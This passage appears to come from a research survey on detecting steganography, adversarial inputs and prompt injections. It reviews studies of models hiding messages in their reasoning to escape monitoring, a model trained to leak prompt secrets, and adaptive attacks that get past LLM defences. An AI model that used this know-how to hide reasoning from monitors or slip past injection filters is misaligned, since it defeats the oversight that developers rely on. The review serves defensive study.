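| A picture | ALASKA#2 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| A picture | DIV2K | 0.68 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Text | ALASKA#2 | 0.58 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Text | DIV2K | 0.60 | 0.96 | 0.97 |

The images looked unchanged to a person, but that did little to prevent detection. Of the seven methods that hide pictures, DeepMIH altered its images the least, yet the two neural networks still scored 0.997 and 0.999 against it on ALASKA#2. The detectors took at most half an hour to train, compared with 153 hours for DeepMIH, and most needed about 1.5 milliseconds per image.

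The scores are high partly because these methods hide a great deal. Mallet (2026) points out in *On the Possible Detectability of Image-in-Image Steganography* that the hidden picture is usually as large as the one that carries it. Hiding it amounts to mixing two pictures, which a standard technique for separating mixed signals can partly undo. A test using only eight numbers from the separated signals was correct up to 84.6% of the time. A different classifier from Sun and colleagues', using the older SRM statistics, was correct over 99% of the time, so their low scores for SRM+EC may partly reflect how they trained it.

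A detector can also learn to recognise a new method from relatively few examples. *StegGNN* (2026) proposes a hiding method and reports that a neural network needed at least 100 pairs of images, one with a message and one without, to detect it with over 95% accuracy. Anyone with the hiding program can easily make these pairs, but a suspicious image alone isn't enough to make them. The sender can also make detection harder by hiding less data.

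### Photographs from an unfamiliar camera

Sun and colleagues' detectors performed much worse on hiding methods or image collections missing from their training data. In *Tackle CSM in JPEG Steganalysis with Data Adaptation*, Abecidan, Itier and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of changing only the photographs. They used pictures from three Flickr users, each with a different camera, and hid messages in half of the test images. The table shows the percentage of images that a detector misjudged for each set of training images. Guessing would misjudge 50%.

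| Training images | Sony | Nikon | Canon |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the same user | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| From elsewhere, matched only in compression | 38 | 33 | 46 |
| A mixture of eight sources | 15 | 10 | 37 |
| Processed to imitate the user's images | 9 | 10 | 27 |

A detector misjudged 1% of the Canon images when it was trained on the same user's photographs, but did little better than guessing when it was trained on other photographs. Cameras and editing programs remove noise and sharpen edges, which changes how neighbouring pixels relate to each other. The detector looks for hidden messages in these faint relationships, so it can mistake unfamiliar processing for a message or overlook a real one.

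The last row shows the results of Abecidan and colleagues' remedy, a program called TADA. It learns from 500 of the suspect's images, without being told which contain messages, how to process other photographs so that their noise looks similar. It then trains the detector on those processed photographs. This helped with all three cameras, but the detector still misjudged more than a quarter of the Canon images.

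The errors could be larger in practice, because the researchers assumed that the defender knows the hiding method, used sets of images that had all gone through the same processing, and hid a lot of data in each image. A sender who knows about the problem can also choose photographs with unusual processing.

### Messages in generated text

Detectors for text have the same weakness. *STEGOGUARD-LM* (2026) notes that their accuracy depends on the texts and hiding methods in their training data and falls on unfamiliar ones. Tools that recognise machine-written text don't solve the problem when people routinely use language models, because the defender then has to distinguish a model's ordinary output from output of the same model that carries a message.

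A company may not even have the model's ordinary output for comparison. In *Hide and Seek in Embedding Space*, Westphal, Navaie and Rosas (2026) consider a model secretly trained to leak confidential details from its prompts through its choice of words. Any further training changes a model's output, so a small shift in perplexity or relative entropy isn't enough to tell whether the training was malicious. They showed that a large amount of hidden data can fit within the shifts that ordinary training causes.

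They therefore trained simple classifiers to read the secret from the activations in the model's later layers. The classifiers were up to 33% more accurate on the secretly trained models than on the originals. The method worked even when the researchers couldn't recover the secret from the text, but it requires access to the activations, which a warden who sees only the letters doesn't have.

A warden can also try to destroy messages without detecting them, as the wartime censors did. The proof of perfect security assumes that every word reaches Bob unchanged. Sun and colleagues found that compression on social media sites can make a message hidden in an image unreadable, although senders could save part of it by allowing for compression when they trained their hiding program.

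### Does the text help its intended reader more?

Language models often write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers monitor this text for signs of misbehaviour. A model that could hide information in its reasoning would escape this monitoring. Looking for unusual text is an unreliable way to find hidden information because nobody has a collection of reasoning known to be free of it, and normal reasoning varies from model to model. OpenAI's o3, for example, sometimes uses strange words in its reasoning, and researchers can't tell whether these words are a code or a harmless by-product of training.

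Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, propose to measure what the text does for its readers. They compare a Receiver, which may know the code, with a Sentinel, a trusted model that doesn't. Each attempts a task with and without the text, and the difference is its gain. The steganographic gap is

gap = Receiver's gain − Sentinel's gain

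Suppose the Receiver and the Sentinel each answer half the questions correctly without the text, and that with it the Receiver gets 90% right and the Sentinel 60%. Their gains are 40 and 10 percentage points, so the gap is 30. Dividing the gap by the Receiver's gain gives a normalised gap of 0.75, meaning the Sentinel missed three quarters of the benefit the Receiver got from the text.

Simmons's warden couldn't run this test, because Bob can't read a letter and then answer as if he hadn't. A developer can run a model as often as needed, with and without the text. The model that wrote the reasoning can also serve as the Receiver.

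Anwar and colleagues first tested the measure on codes they had created. In one experiment, models had to track a coin through a series of flips. One model reasoned in plain words, another wrote "Sun" for heads and "Moon" for tails, and a third could also use "East" and "West".

| Receiver | Sentinel | Normalised gap |
|---|---|---|
| Four codewords | Plain words | 0.92 |
| Two codewords | Plain words | 0.70 |
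| Four codewords | Two codewords | 0.29 |

When the Receiver and Sentinel were the same model, the gap was close to zero. The last two rows differ greatly even though the Sentinel was missing two codewords in both, so counting missing codewords wouldn't have predicted the result.

In a more realistic test, the researchers trained GPT-4.1 to reason in a cipher while it planted a backdoor in a program. The Receiver and the Sentinel had to find the input that activates the backdoor. The gap grew as the number of training examples rose from 2,000 to 6,000. It was smaller for Sentinels based on GPT-4.1 than for those based on GPT-5, perhaps because a related model can partly decode the cipher.

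The measure can also help make reasoning readable. Anwar and colleagues trained a small model to paraphrase the coin reasoning, rewarding it for a small gap and penalising it if the Receiver's answer changed. The gap almost disappeared, because the paraphrases let the Sentinel use information that had helped only the Receiver. When the Sentinel was allowed to think for longer, it worked out the codewords more often, and the gap also shrank.

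### What the gap can miss

The result depends on the task the tester chooses, so a test that uses only one task can miss a hidden message. In one experiment, a simple cipher scrambled the words of some reasoning but left the numbers unchanged. The gap was near zero when the task was to answer the original question, because the numbers were enough for that, but it was large when the task was to tell whether the text contained a remark about being tested.

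A positive gap may only mean that the Sentinel is less capable than the Receiver, so Anwar and colleagues recommend comparing several Sentinels. The test can also miss a hidden message if the Receiver recognises the test and deliberately does badly. The researchers estimated each model's ability by prompting it, and if the prompts don't bring out a model's full ability, the measured gap will be too large or too small. The test also misses information that the Receiver uses only after the test has finished.

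Text with a gap of zero can still be harmful. Anwar and colleagues trained a model to summarise loan applications and then decide on them from the summary. In the training data, English applicants were always rejected and Welsh applicants always accepted. The model learned to describe English applicants in a negative tone and Welsh ones in a positive tone, without naming their nationality. The Sentinel and the Receiver both predicted the decisions from the summaries with 88% accuracy, so there was no positive gap. By the researchers' definition this isn't steganography, because any capable model can use the tone. The tone still lets the model discriminate by nationality, and a defender would have to look for that discrimination by other means.

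In principle, the gap can reveal even a perfectly secure message, since the Receiver has to use the information for it to matter. The main experiments used ciphers, codewords and tone, so they don't show how well the gap works when the text is statistically identical to ordinary output.

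## When can an attacker who knows of the check blend in?

An attacker who knows of a misfit check can usually get past it if they can learn what the detector treats as normal and the attack still works when made to look normal. Researchers have shown this for computer programs, network traffic, photographs and AI agents. Blending in is harder when the harm requires an unusual step, or when what counts as normal depends on facts the attacker can't learn.

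### Imitating a normal program

Security researchers faced this problem long before language models existed. A running program makes system calls, which are requests to the operating system to do things such as open a file or send data. One kind of intrusion detector records every sequence of six consecutive calls that a program makes in normal use, and later flags any sequence it has not recorded. In *Mimicry Attacks on Host-Based Intrusion Detection Systems*, Wagner and Soto (2002) tried to evade pH, a detector of this kind.

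They trained pH for two days on the normal behaviour of a file server and confirmed that it caught a publicly available attack on that server. They then wrote a program to search for a disguised version of the attack, with harmless calls added between the harmful ones so that every run of six calls matched the record. The search found none, because three of the attack's calls never occurred in the server's normal behaviour and adding harmless calls could not hide them.

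Wagner and Soto then changed the attack to do a different kind of harm that didn't need those three calls. After a few hours, they had a sequence of more than 130 calls that matched the record completely, and only eight of those calls carried out the attack.

Wagner and Soto checked this sequence against the recorded behaviour but did not build it into a working attack, and tested only one attack on one program. The result therefore shows that such a disguise can exist, but not how often an attacker could find one. It also shows that the detector, pH, defined normal behaviour loosely. pH recorded which calls the server made but not their details, so opening a harmless file and opening the password file looked the same. They recommend recording those details and keeping the profile of normal behaviour as narrow as possible.

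### Matching the statistics of web traffic

In *Polymorphic Blending Attacks* (2006), Fogla, Sharif and colleagues did something similar with network traffic. They targeted PAYL, a detector that counts how often each of the 256 possible byte values appears in normal packets of a given length. Web requests are mostly printable characters, while attack code contains many unprintable bytes, so PAYL easily detected the original attack. The researchers re-encoded the attack and padded it until its byte counts were close to those of normal requests.

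PAYL was trained on 14 days of traffic, more than four million packets, but the attacker needed between 8 and 40 packets to build a good enough copy of its profile. A version of PAYL that counts pairs of bytes was only slightly harder to evade. Pair counts describe traffic in more detail, but they also vary more among harmless packets, so the defender has to set a higher threshold.

A stricter threshold forced the attacker to spread the code over more packets. For the shortest packets, 418 bytes long, the number rose from 5 to 17 as the defender increased the false positive rate from 0.01% to 10%. But this attack had to send about 10,000 bytes anyway to work, and 17 such packets hold only about 7,100, so even a 10% false positive rate wouldn't have made the attack longer.

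### Making the whole scene fit

Photographs provide a clearer test of context, because researchers can measure which objects normally appear together. SCEME, an image detector by Li and colleagues, checks whether a stop sign or speed limit sign suits its surroundings. It had an AUROC above 0.95 in nine of twelve tests. Using context helped most when false alarms had to be rare. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, SCEME caught 54% of 1,000 altered stop signs, while a version that didn't explicitly use the relations between parts of the scene caught 33%. At a rate of 10%, SCEME caught 93% and the other version caught 91%.

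The attacks in those tests changed one object and did not account for the check. A year later, in *ADC*, Yin, Li and colleagues (2021), a team that included several of SCEME's developers, tested an attack designed to evade it. They made slight changes to pixels across the whole image, chosen both to fool the object recogniser and to make the scene look consistent to SCEME. One altered photograph would still have looked to a person like a car in a car park, but the recogniser reported the car as a television and part of the car park as a table, which is more usual near a television.

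The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded. With SCEME running, an attack succeeds only if it fools the recogniser and also passes the check. The figures with SCEME are the product of the two rates that Yin and colleagues report, and they set SCEME to flag 10% of harmless images. PASCAL VOC and MS COCO are two standard collections of photographs.

| Attacker's goal | Collection | No check | SCEME, ordinary attack | SCEME, adaptive attack |
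|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change an object's label | PASCAL VOC | 97 | 19 | 80 |
| Hide an object | PASCAL VOC | 99 | 30 | 86 |
| Make an object appear | PASCAL VOC | 91 | 39 | 66 |
| Change an object's label | MS COCO | 93 | 11 | 73 |
| Hide an object | MS COCO | 97 | 11 | 69 |
| Make an object appear | MS COCO | 78 | 15 | 57 |

SCEME stopped most of the ordinary attacks but fewer than half of the adaptive ones. It still helped somewhat, since the adaptive attacks succeeded less often than ordinary attacks did with no check. They also tended to succeed less often in pictures with more objects, probably because the attacker had to make more things fit together.

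### Ten detectors of altered images

Other detectors are like SCEME in this respect. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detectors from seven papers. The detectors were meant to recognise images that an attacker has altered, usually too slightly for a person to notice, so that a classifier mislabels them. Carlini and Wagner considered an attacker who doesn't know about the detector, one who knows its design but not its exact settings, and one who knows everything about it.

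One detector caught 98.5% of altered handwritten digits when the attacker didn't know about it, but every attack succeeded when the attacker knew everything. The attacker had to change the images only slightly more, raising the average distance between the original and altered pixel values from 2.05 to 2.26.

Another detector relied on a statistical difference between natural and altered digits. Carlini and Wagner traced the difference to the pixels around the border, which are almost always blank in that collection. Existing attacks changed those pixels but didn't need to. The difference did not exist in a collection of small colour photographs.

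Against an attacker with full knowledge, five of the ten detectors provided no extra protection, three provided a little, and two helped only on simple images. The best result came from a detector that compares an image's internal representation with those of normal images. To evade it on handwritten digits, the attacker had to increase the average change from 2.05 to 3.81, which is large enough for people to begin to notice. On the colour photographs, however, it rated 80% of the altered images as more normal than the originals.

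### Twelve defences for language models

Eight years later, *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve language-model defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections in a similar way. Some add warnings or markers to the prompt, some train the model to resist, some filter its input, and some rely on a secret the attacker isn't supposed to know. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. Attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

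The main automated prompt injection attack used a language model to propose new wordings based on the results of earlier attempts, with up to 800 attempts per scenario. When the defence was a filter, the attacker also saw the filter's score. The table shows results on 80 AgentDojo scenarios, with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent. The clean utility figures come from the full benchmark. Model Armor is a commercial filter from Google.

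| Defence | Clean utility (%) | Static attack success (%) | Adaptive attack success (%) | Median attempts to first success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74 | 30 | 100 | 13 |
| Prompt Guard | 72 | 26 | 94 | 21 |
| Model Armor | 59 | 28 | 90 | 22 |
| Protect AI | 39 | 15 | 90 | 30 |
| MELON | 58 | 0 | 89 | 20 |
| PIGuard | 39 | 0 | 71 | 46 |

Many of the wordings that got past the filters presented the attacker's action as a routine part of the user's task, so a filter strict enough to catch them would also flag a lot of harmless text.

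The researchers also ran a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. In each of the 29 scenarios that both people and the automated search attempted, at least one person succeeded, while the search succeeded in 69% of them. This comparison somewhat favours the people, because many of them tried each scenario and the search ran only once.

These figures describe attackers with plenty of time and computing power. Nasr and colleagues wanted to know whether each defence could be broken at all, not how much effort a typical criminal would need. They also counted an attack as successful even if the agent failed to finish the user's task, a failure that might alert the user. The models date from 2025, and the best recent models resist known injections much better. However, a low success rate for static attacks can be misleading. The static attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini,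 even with no added defence, but the adaptive search succeeded in 75% of scenarios.

### Is detection easier than getting the answer right?

Tramèr (2021) proved in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that detecting adversarial images and classifying them correctly are more closely related tasks than they look. Many researchers had turned to detection because it seemed easier than building a classifier that attackers can't fool. A detector only has to notice that something is wrong with an image, whereas the classifier has to work out what the image shows.

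Take a system that labels images but may also reject them. The attacker can change an image by at most some distance ε. The system is robust on an image if it labels the original correctly and, for every altered version within ε, either gives the correct label or rejects it. Tramèr showed how to turn such a system into a classifier that never rejects anything and withstands changes of up to ε/2:

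1. Give the altered image to the original system. If it returns a label, use that label.
2. If it rejects the image, search all images within ε/2 of the altered one for an image that the system accepts, and use the label of that image.

The search always has something to find, because the unaltered original lies within ε/2 and the system accepts it. It may find a different image first, but the label will still be correct. That image is at most ε/2 from the altered one, which is at most ε/2 from the original, so

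distance from the original ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε

The original system was robust up to ε, so it can't have accepted this image with a wrong label. Conversely, by a similar argument, one can turn a classifier that withstands ε/2 into a detector that withstands ε.

The weakness of this result is the search in step 2, because checking all the nearby images for a neural network would take an impractical amount of computation. The proof therefore doesn't rule out a practical detector where no practical classifier exists. Tramèr replies that lack of data seems to limit robust classifiers more than lack of computing power does, and the conversion needs no extra data. If that is right, a claim of very robust detection should surprise us as much as the equivalent claim about classification.

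For example, suppose researchers claim that a detector is robust on 90% of images when the attacker can change each pixel by up to 8 brightness levels out of 255. This claim implies a classifier that is robust on 90% of images to changes of up to 4 levels, but the best known classifier was robust on about 79% without extra training data. Tramèr applied this check to 14 published detectors. The claims for 12 of them implied classifiers far better than any that existed, and other researchers had already broken many of these detectors.

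The theorem applies to attackers who start with a genuine input and can change it only by a limited amount. People who write phishing emails or injected instructions from scratch have no such limit, so the theorem has little direct relevance to those attacks.

### Does the attack need its odd feature?

A detector that relies on a feature the attack doesn't need works only until attackers find out about it. Changes to border pixels revealed that digits had been altered but didn't help the attack, so an attacker who knew about the check could leave those pixels unchanged. Early jailbreak suffixes were gibberish, but they didn't need to be, since later searches found readable suffixes that worked.

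Other features are harder to remove because the attack depends on them. Wagner and Soto couldn't hide the three unusual system calls and had to give up what those calls did. Someone who steals passwords by email usually has to send the victim to a page the attacker controls. But an attacker may be able to choose a different kind of harm. Wagner and Soto point out that an attacker who controls a mail program could make it reverse the meaning of an occasional email without making any unusual system calls, so their detector would not flag it.

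### How much does the attacker know about what is normal?

Software behaves much the same on any computer with the same version and settings, so Wagner and Soto assumed that an attacker could learn what was normal on one machine by studying others. They did not test this, but experiments with images provide evidence for it. Yin and colleagues repeated their attack without access to SCEME's settings or training data, by training their own copy on similar photographs and designing the attack against that copy. On PASCAL VOC, 81% of the attacks that changed an object's label succeeded, about the same as with full access. Carlini and Wagner split a set of training images evenly between the attacker and the defender. Their attack on the detector that had caught 98.5% of altered digits still succeeded 98% of the time.

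Keeping the design of a defence secret may help a little. Nasr and colleagues attacked MELON, a defence that masks the user's request with a hidden prompt, both with and without information about how it works. When the agent was Llama 3.3, the attack succeeded 95% of the time with this information and 76% without it.

A secret works better if it differs from one defender to the next. Fogla and colleagues suggest that a detector could count pairs of bytes separated by a randomly chosen gap, so that an attacker who knows the design still has to guess the gap. Their tests of this were only preliminary. People have such secrets without trying. For example, a stranger can find out a lecturer's job title but probably not what the lecturer agreed with a supervisor this morning. An attacker who has taken over the supervisor's email account may know that too.

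### Can the attacker practise?

An attacker with a copy of the detector can test attacks in private. Wagner and Soto's search needed only the detector's record of normal behaviour and never contacted the server. An attacker without a copy has to learn from the target's responses. In Nasr and colleagues' tests, the search usually made little further progress after 100 to 200 attempts, so a limit of 200 attempts would have stopped few attacks. The median number of attempts to first success was at least 13 in every test they report, so a limit of ten might have stopped many.

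The low attack success rates for CAD and ARGUS are less reassuring than they seem because the attackers in those tests had few attempts. Some real attackers have few attempts too. If a phisher writes to a single accountant, one failed email can lead to a report and put the whole office on guard.

### What does blending in cost?

Blending in sometimes weakens the attack. In Yin and colleagues' tests on PASCAL VOC, attacks that added a false object fooled the recogniser 91% of the time when the attacker ignored SCEME and 68% when the attack also had to pass that check. Against PAYL, by contrast, the padding fitted within data that the attacker had to send anyway.

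Evasion may seem difficult only because nobody has found a good method yet. Carlini and Wagner's first adaptive attack on one detector failed because of how they had set up the search, and the detector still caught 60% of the altered images. They beat the detector after changing the setup. Early fluent jailbreak suffixes also lost much of their strength until researchers found a better way to write them. A defender who has tested only one adaptive attack therefore doesn't know how hard the detector is to evade.

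### Is a check worth having if attackers can beat it?

Nasr and colleagues recommend detectors as a useful but limited part of a defence, because they are easy to install and stop some unskilled attackers. PIGuard was the most effective detector in their tests, raising the median number of attempts from 13 to 46 and stopping 29% of the adaptive attacks. But with PIGuard the agent completed only 39% of ordinary tasks, compared with 74% without it, a drop few businesses would accept.

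The contest results are mixed on how much the defences hindered human attackers. Against one version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, 11.1% of submissions succeeded without MELON and 0.4% with it. Against one version of GPT-5, MELON made no clear difference (1.9% without it and 2.4% with it). On five of the six models, the success rate was higher with Prompt Guard than without it. The filter is unlikely to have helped the attackers, so these rates probably depend a lot on who took part and how long they kept trying.

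It may also be enough for one attacker to do the extra work, since others can then copy the way past a popular check. Wagner and Soto picked an attack more or less at random and noticed that it already included steps to escape from a common protective measure, whether or not the target used it. Many other attacks contained the same code, which their authors had probably copied from one another.

A check can stay useful longer if it limits what the attacker can change. When Yin and colleagues allowed changes only to the target object's pixels, the attack's success rate on PASCAL VOC dropped from 80% to 59% for changing a label and from 66% to 33% for making an object appear. This restriction is closer to what someone with a sticker can do to a real road sign.

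Some defences for AI agents apply this idea more strictly by fixing the agent's plan before it reads any outside text, so an injected instruction can't add a step, however natural it looks. Nasr and colleagues left them out of their tests because the attack would certainly have failed in most of the scenarios. But these defences suit only tasks whose steps the agent can plan in advance, and an attacker who can't add a payment may still be able to change the account number on a bill.

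## How often does harmless content look out of place?

Harmless content looks out of place often enough that most of a detector's alarms are false when attacks are rare. In a recent test, injection detectors flagged from none to more than 90% of the harmless records that an AI agent's tools returned. A weak warning sign can still help if it leads to a second check that relies on different evidence.

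### Why rare attacks make most alarms false

Suppose a company's AI system receives a million inputs, of which 100 are attacks, and its detector has a 95% detection rate and a 1% false positive rate. The detector flags 95 attacks and about 10,000 harmless inputs, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred is real. Bayes' rule gives the general formula:

share of alarms that are real = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

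Here π is the share of inputs that are attacks, d is the detection rate and f is the false positive rate. With π at 0.0001 and d at 0.95:

| False positive rate | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 9% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 49% |
| 0.001% | 10 | 90% |

Catching all 100 attacks instead of 95 would hardly change these shares. The false positive rate has to be close to 0.01% for half of the alarms to be real.

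Axelsson (2000) did this calculation in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* for a small computer network that produces a million log records a day, assuming two intrusions a day that each affect ten records. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false positive rate of about 0.001% for two thirds of its alarms to be real. At 100 false alarms a day, only about 2% would be real, and Axelsson expected the person on duty to stop paying attention. Studies of operators in power stations and paper mills suggested that people lose faith in an alarm even when half of its warnings are real, but nobody had tested this in computer security.

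Such low rates are possible for a narrow task. Ho and colleagues' lateral phishing detector, for example, had a false positive rate below 0.001%.

Laboratory tests are often too small to show whether a detector's false positive rate is very low. *PVDetector* (2026), for example, uses 100 harmless queries to set each detector's threshold so that it flags at most 1% of them. A detector that flags none of the 100 could still flag 3% of harmless inputs overall. To be 95% confident that its false positive rate is below 0.01%, testers would have to run it on about 30,000 harmless inputs without a single false alarm.

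### Why anomaly detectors struggled outside the laboratory

By 2010, researchers had worked on anomaly detection for computer networks for over two decades, but few organisations relied on it. Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson gave several reasons in *Outside the Closed World* (2010). Normal traffic varies far more than people expect, even within one network. Errors also matter more than in a task like recommending books, because a security analyst has to investigate every false alarm and a missed attack can do serious damage. Sommer and Paxson also pointed out that operators need to know what unusual activity means. A detector can report that a computer is sending more data than usual, but not whether somebody is stealing files or has installed a new backup program.

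All three problems also affect language. *Beyond Explicit Refusals* found that clean passages in a collection of general questions had an average perplexity of 29.0 with a standard deviation of 101.1, so a few harmless passages must have scored extremely high. The planted passages averaged 12.2, with a standard deviation of 2.1.

The harm from an error depends on what the system does with flagged content. A mail filter can put a harmless email in a spam folder, where the recipient may still find it. If a filter removes a harmless record that an agent needs, the agent may be unable to finish its task, which is one reason strict filters lowered agents' benchmark performance when there was no attack. Unusual content may be an even weaker sign of malice in language, since whether an instruction is legitimate often depends on facts outside the text.

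Sommer and Paxson advised researchers to give detectors narrow tasks. This probably helps with language too, because an agent that only changes airline bookings receives less varied text than a general assistant does.

### What ordinary content sets off alarms?

Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, measured false alarms on the kind of text that agents read. Liu ran the correct sequence of tool calls for each task in AgentDojo and in τ-bench, a benchmark that simulates customer service for a shop and an airline. The runs included no attacks, so the tool outputs, 339 from AgentDojo and 1,533 from τ-bench, were all known to be harmless. Liu then scored them with fifteen detectors at their default thresholds.

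PIGuard flagged 29.5% of the AgentDojo outputs, including a message confirming a password update, which it gave the maximum score of 1.00. ProtectAI v2 flagged 30.1% of the AgentDojo outputs and 66.9% of the τ-bench outputs, but only 1.2% of business emails and 0.5% of web pages, so testing it on ordinary prose would not have revealed this problem. Some newer detectors did much better. Horizon-Labs, trained on material like an agent's tool outputs, flagged none of the AgentDojo outputs and 0.7% of those from τ-bench.

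An agent usually reads several outputs for each task, and one false alarm can stop it. PIGuard would have stopped 59.8% of the AgentDojo tasks. Even with a false positive rate of 1%, a task that needs 20 outputs has an 18% chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.99²⁰).

Other kinds of ordinary content cause trouble as well:

- **Code and web formatting.** PIGuard flagged 24.6% of passages from README files, which explain how to use a piece of software. The flagged passages were full of tables, badges and links, and the rate fell to 5.6% when Liu removed the formatting. *MalTool* (2026) found that several detectors often flag the code of harmless tools for AI agents. Two of its authors inspected 200 flagged tools and found nothing explicitly malicious.
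- **Pasted tables and records.** Removing the field labels from AgentDojo outputs and leaving only the values cut PIGuard's false positive rate from 20.0% to 6.7% on another set of outputs.
- **Mixed languages.** *Construction-Driven Injection* (2026) gives a preliminary estimate that a language-identification filter wrongly flags about 3% of natural questions as mixed or in the wrong language. People who really do switch languages within a sentence would probably set it off more often.
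- **Text separated from the request behind it.** *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars* (2024) gives the example of a few sentences about a capybara that is an astrophysicist. They are what one would expect if somebody asked for them, but a detector that never sees the request finds them surprising.
- **Quoted attacks.** A security bulletin may reproduce an injected command word for word to warn its readers. A filter that looks only at the command can't distinguish the warning from the attack.
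- **New contacts.** A new client is outside the user's known contacts, which DriftNet treats as a warning sign. Pinjari and Saint-Germain report that DriftNet flagged 2.9% of harmless synthetic runs designed to look suspicious.

A detector can also mistake normal behavior for an attack. *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026) examines a detector meant to catch an agent leaking information from its memory. In harmless sessions, it flagged every run in which the agent looked up a stored fact before sending an email. An agent does this when it checks a deadline and then emails its team. The harmless and malicious runs differed only in the recipient's address, which the detector did not check.

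### Alarms set off by single words

Injection detectors learn from examples of attacks, and many of those examples contain words such as "ignore". A detector can do well in training by reacting to the word, whatever the sentence means. Li and Liu (2024) built a test called NotInject to measure this in *InjecGuard*. They looked for words that ranked higher by frequency in attacks than in harmless prompts, then used a language model and three people with security expertise to discard irrelevant ones. GPT-4o-mini wrote 113 harmless sentences containing one of the 113 remaining words, 113 containing two, and 113 containing three. One harmless use is asking whether it is safe to ignore a warning in a program.

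The table compares six detectors, two of which (GPT-4o and Llama Guard 3) are large language models asked to judge the input.

| Detector | NotInject sentences flagged (%) | Other harmless text flagged (%) | Attacks detected (%) | Time per input (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard | 99.1 | 73.2 | 97.1 | 15 |
| ProtectAI v2 | 43.4 | 13.8 | 48.6 | 16 |
| Lakera Guard | 12.4 | 9.1 | 53.2 | 710 |
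| GPT-4o | 13.3 | 9.2 | 79.1 | 7,907 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.3 | 4.8 | 28.3 | 787 |
| InjecGuard | 12.7 | 14.3 | 77.4 | 15 |

Prompt Guard detected nearly every attack but also flagged nearly every harmless sentence that contained an attack word. Llama Guard 3 almost never flagged these harmless sentences but missed most attacks.

InjecGuard is Li and Liu's own detector. They trained a first version, ran it on each token in its vocabulary separately, and noted which ones it flagged as attacks. They then added 1,000 harmless sentences containing those tokens to the training data and retrained it from scratch. This reduced false alarms on NotInject from 35.7% to 12.7% and slightly improved detection. With 2,000 added sentences, false alarms fell to 7.4%, but detection dropped from 77.4% to 71.1%.

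*PIGuard* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents the detector under its new name, and Liu confirmed that the two versions give identical scores. Training had made the detector less sensitive to single words, but it still flagged the password confirmation. Liu also found that detectors work best on inputs whose form resembles their training data. PIGuard's training data included 53 of the 62 attack instructions that Liu inserted into τ-bench, but only as short prompts. With its threshold set for a 1% false positive rate, PIGuard caught 52.1% of the outputs containing those 53 instructions and 55.8% of those containing the other nine.

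PIGuard's detection rate depends heavily on its threshold. In Liu's test, it caught roughly three quarters of the AgentDojo injections at the default threshold, but only 2.1% at the threshold that limited false alarms to 1%.

Newer safety filters do better on NotInject. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports false positive rates between 0% and 10.6%, and for several filters the rate rose with the number of attack words. However, this test does not measure how many injections a filter catches, as Llama Guard 3's results show.

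### Removing the words, and moving the question

In *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested more directly whether the attack words cause the false alarms. They removed the attack words from the 113 NotInject sentences that contained three of them. ProtectAI v2's false positive rate fell from 53.9% to 23.8%, and Prompt Guard 2's fell from 11.5% to 1.7%. The rate for Deepset, an older classifier, hardly changed (87.6% to 86.7%), because it flagged most of the sentences with or without the attack words. Lakera Guard flagged 58.5% of the original sentences, compared with about 20% in Li and Liu's test. It is a commercial service, so it may have changed between the two studies.

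Li and colleagues also examined StruQ and SecAlign, two defences that retrain the model to resist injections. In many training examples, the injected command comes after the legitimate request, so a model could learn to distrust whatever comes later. To test this, the researchers put two unrelated exam questions in one prompt and counted how often they could find no answer to each. The results for Mistral, an open model, were:

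| Version of Mistral | No answer to first question (%) | No answer to second question (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.7 | 2.3 |
| With StruQ | 2.4 | 62.2 |
| With SecAlign | 1.1 | 89.6 |

A missing answer isn't always a refusal, since the model may have stopped after the first question, but either way the user doesn't get the second answer. The same test on a Llama model gave similar results but is less informative, because the second question went into a separate section for input data, where these defences are supposed to make the model ignore instructions.

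The researchers report a third effect, that the defences lose accuracy on subjects missing from their training data. Most of the figures for this effect equal the averages from the two-question test, so they provide little separate evidence.

### What can a defender do with a weak signal?

A defender can send flagged inputs to a slower, more accurate check instead of blocking them all. GPT-4o took about 7.9 seconds per input in Li and Liu's test, so checking a million inputs one after another would take about 91 days. Checking only the 10,094 that the detector flagged in the opening example would take about 22 hours.

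The system can also ask the user, but people won't read 10,000 warnings carefully, so it should ask only about actions that could do real harm. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes waiting-time policies as a compromise between acting on every alarm and ignoring them all. Waiting makes sense if an intruder is likely to do more suspicious things, but it is dangerous if the next action is an irreversible payment.

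Bayes' rule shows how much a second check can help. In terms of odds, the number of real attacks for each harmless input among those flagged, it becomes

odds after both checks = odds before × (d₁/f₁) × (d₂/f₂)

The odds before any check are 100 to 999,900. Suppose the second check detects 90% of attacks, wrongly flags 1% of harmless inputs, and makes its errors independently of the first. Then the odds are

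(100 / 999,900) × (0.95 / 0.01) × (0.90 / 0.01) ≈ 0.86

About 46% of the inputs that both checks flag are therefore attacks, compared with 0.9% after the first check. But the system now acts on only 85 or 86 of the 100 attacks. It could instead act when either check raises an alarm, which catches more attacks but produces many more false alarms:

| The system acts when | Attacks caught, of 100 | False alarms |
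|---|---|---|
| The first check flags the input | 95 | 9,999 |
| Both checks flag it | 85.5 | 100 |
| Either check flags it | 99.5 | 19,898 |

### When two checks make the same mistakes

These figures assume that the two detectors make errors independently. If both react to words such as "ignore", they will tend to flag the same harmless sentences. If the second detector also flags half of the first one's false alarms, about 5,000 false alarms remain instead of 100, and only 1.7% of the remaining alarms are real.

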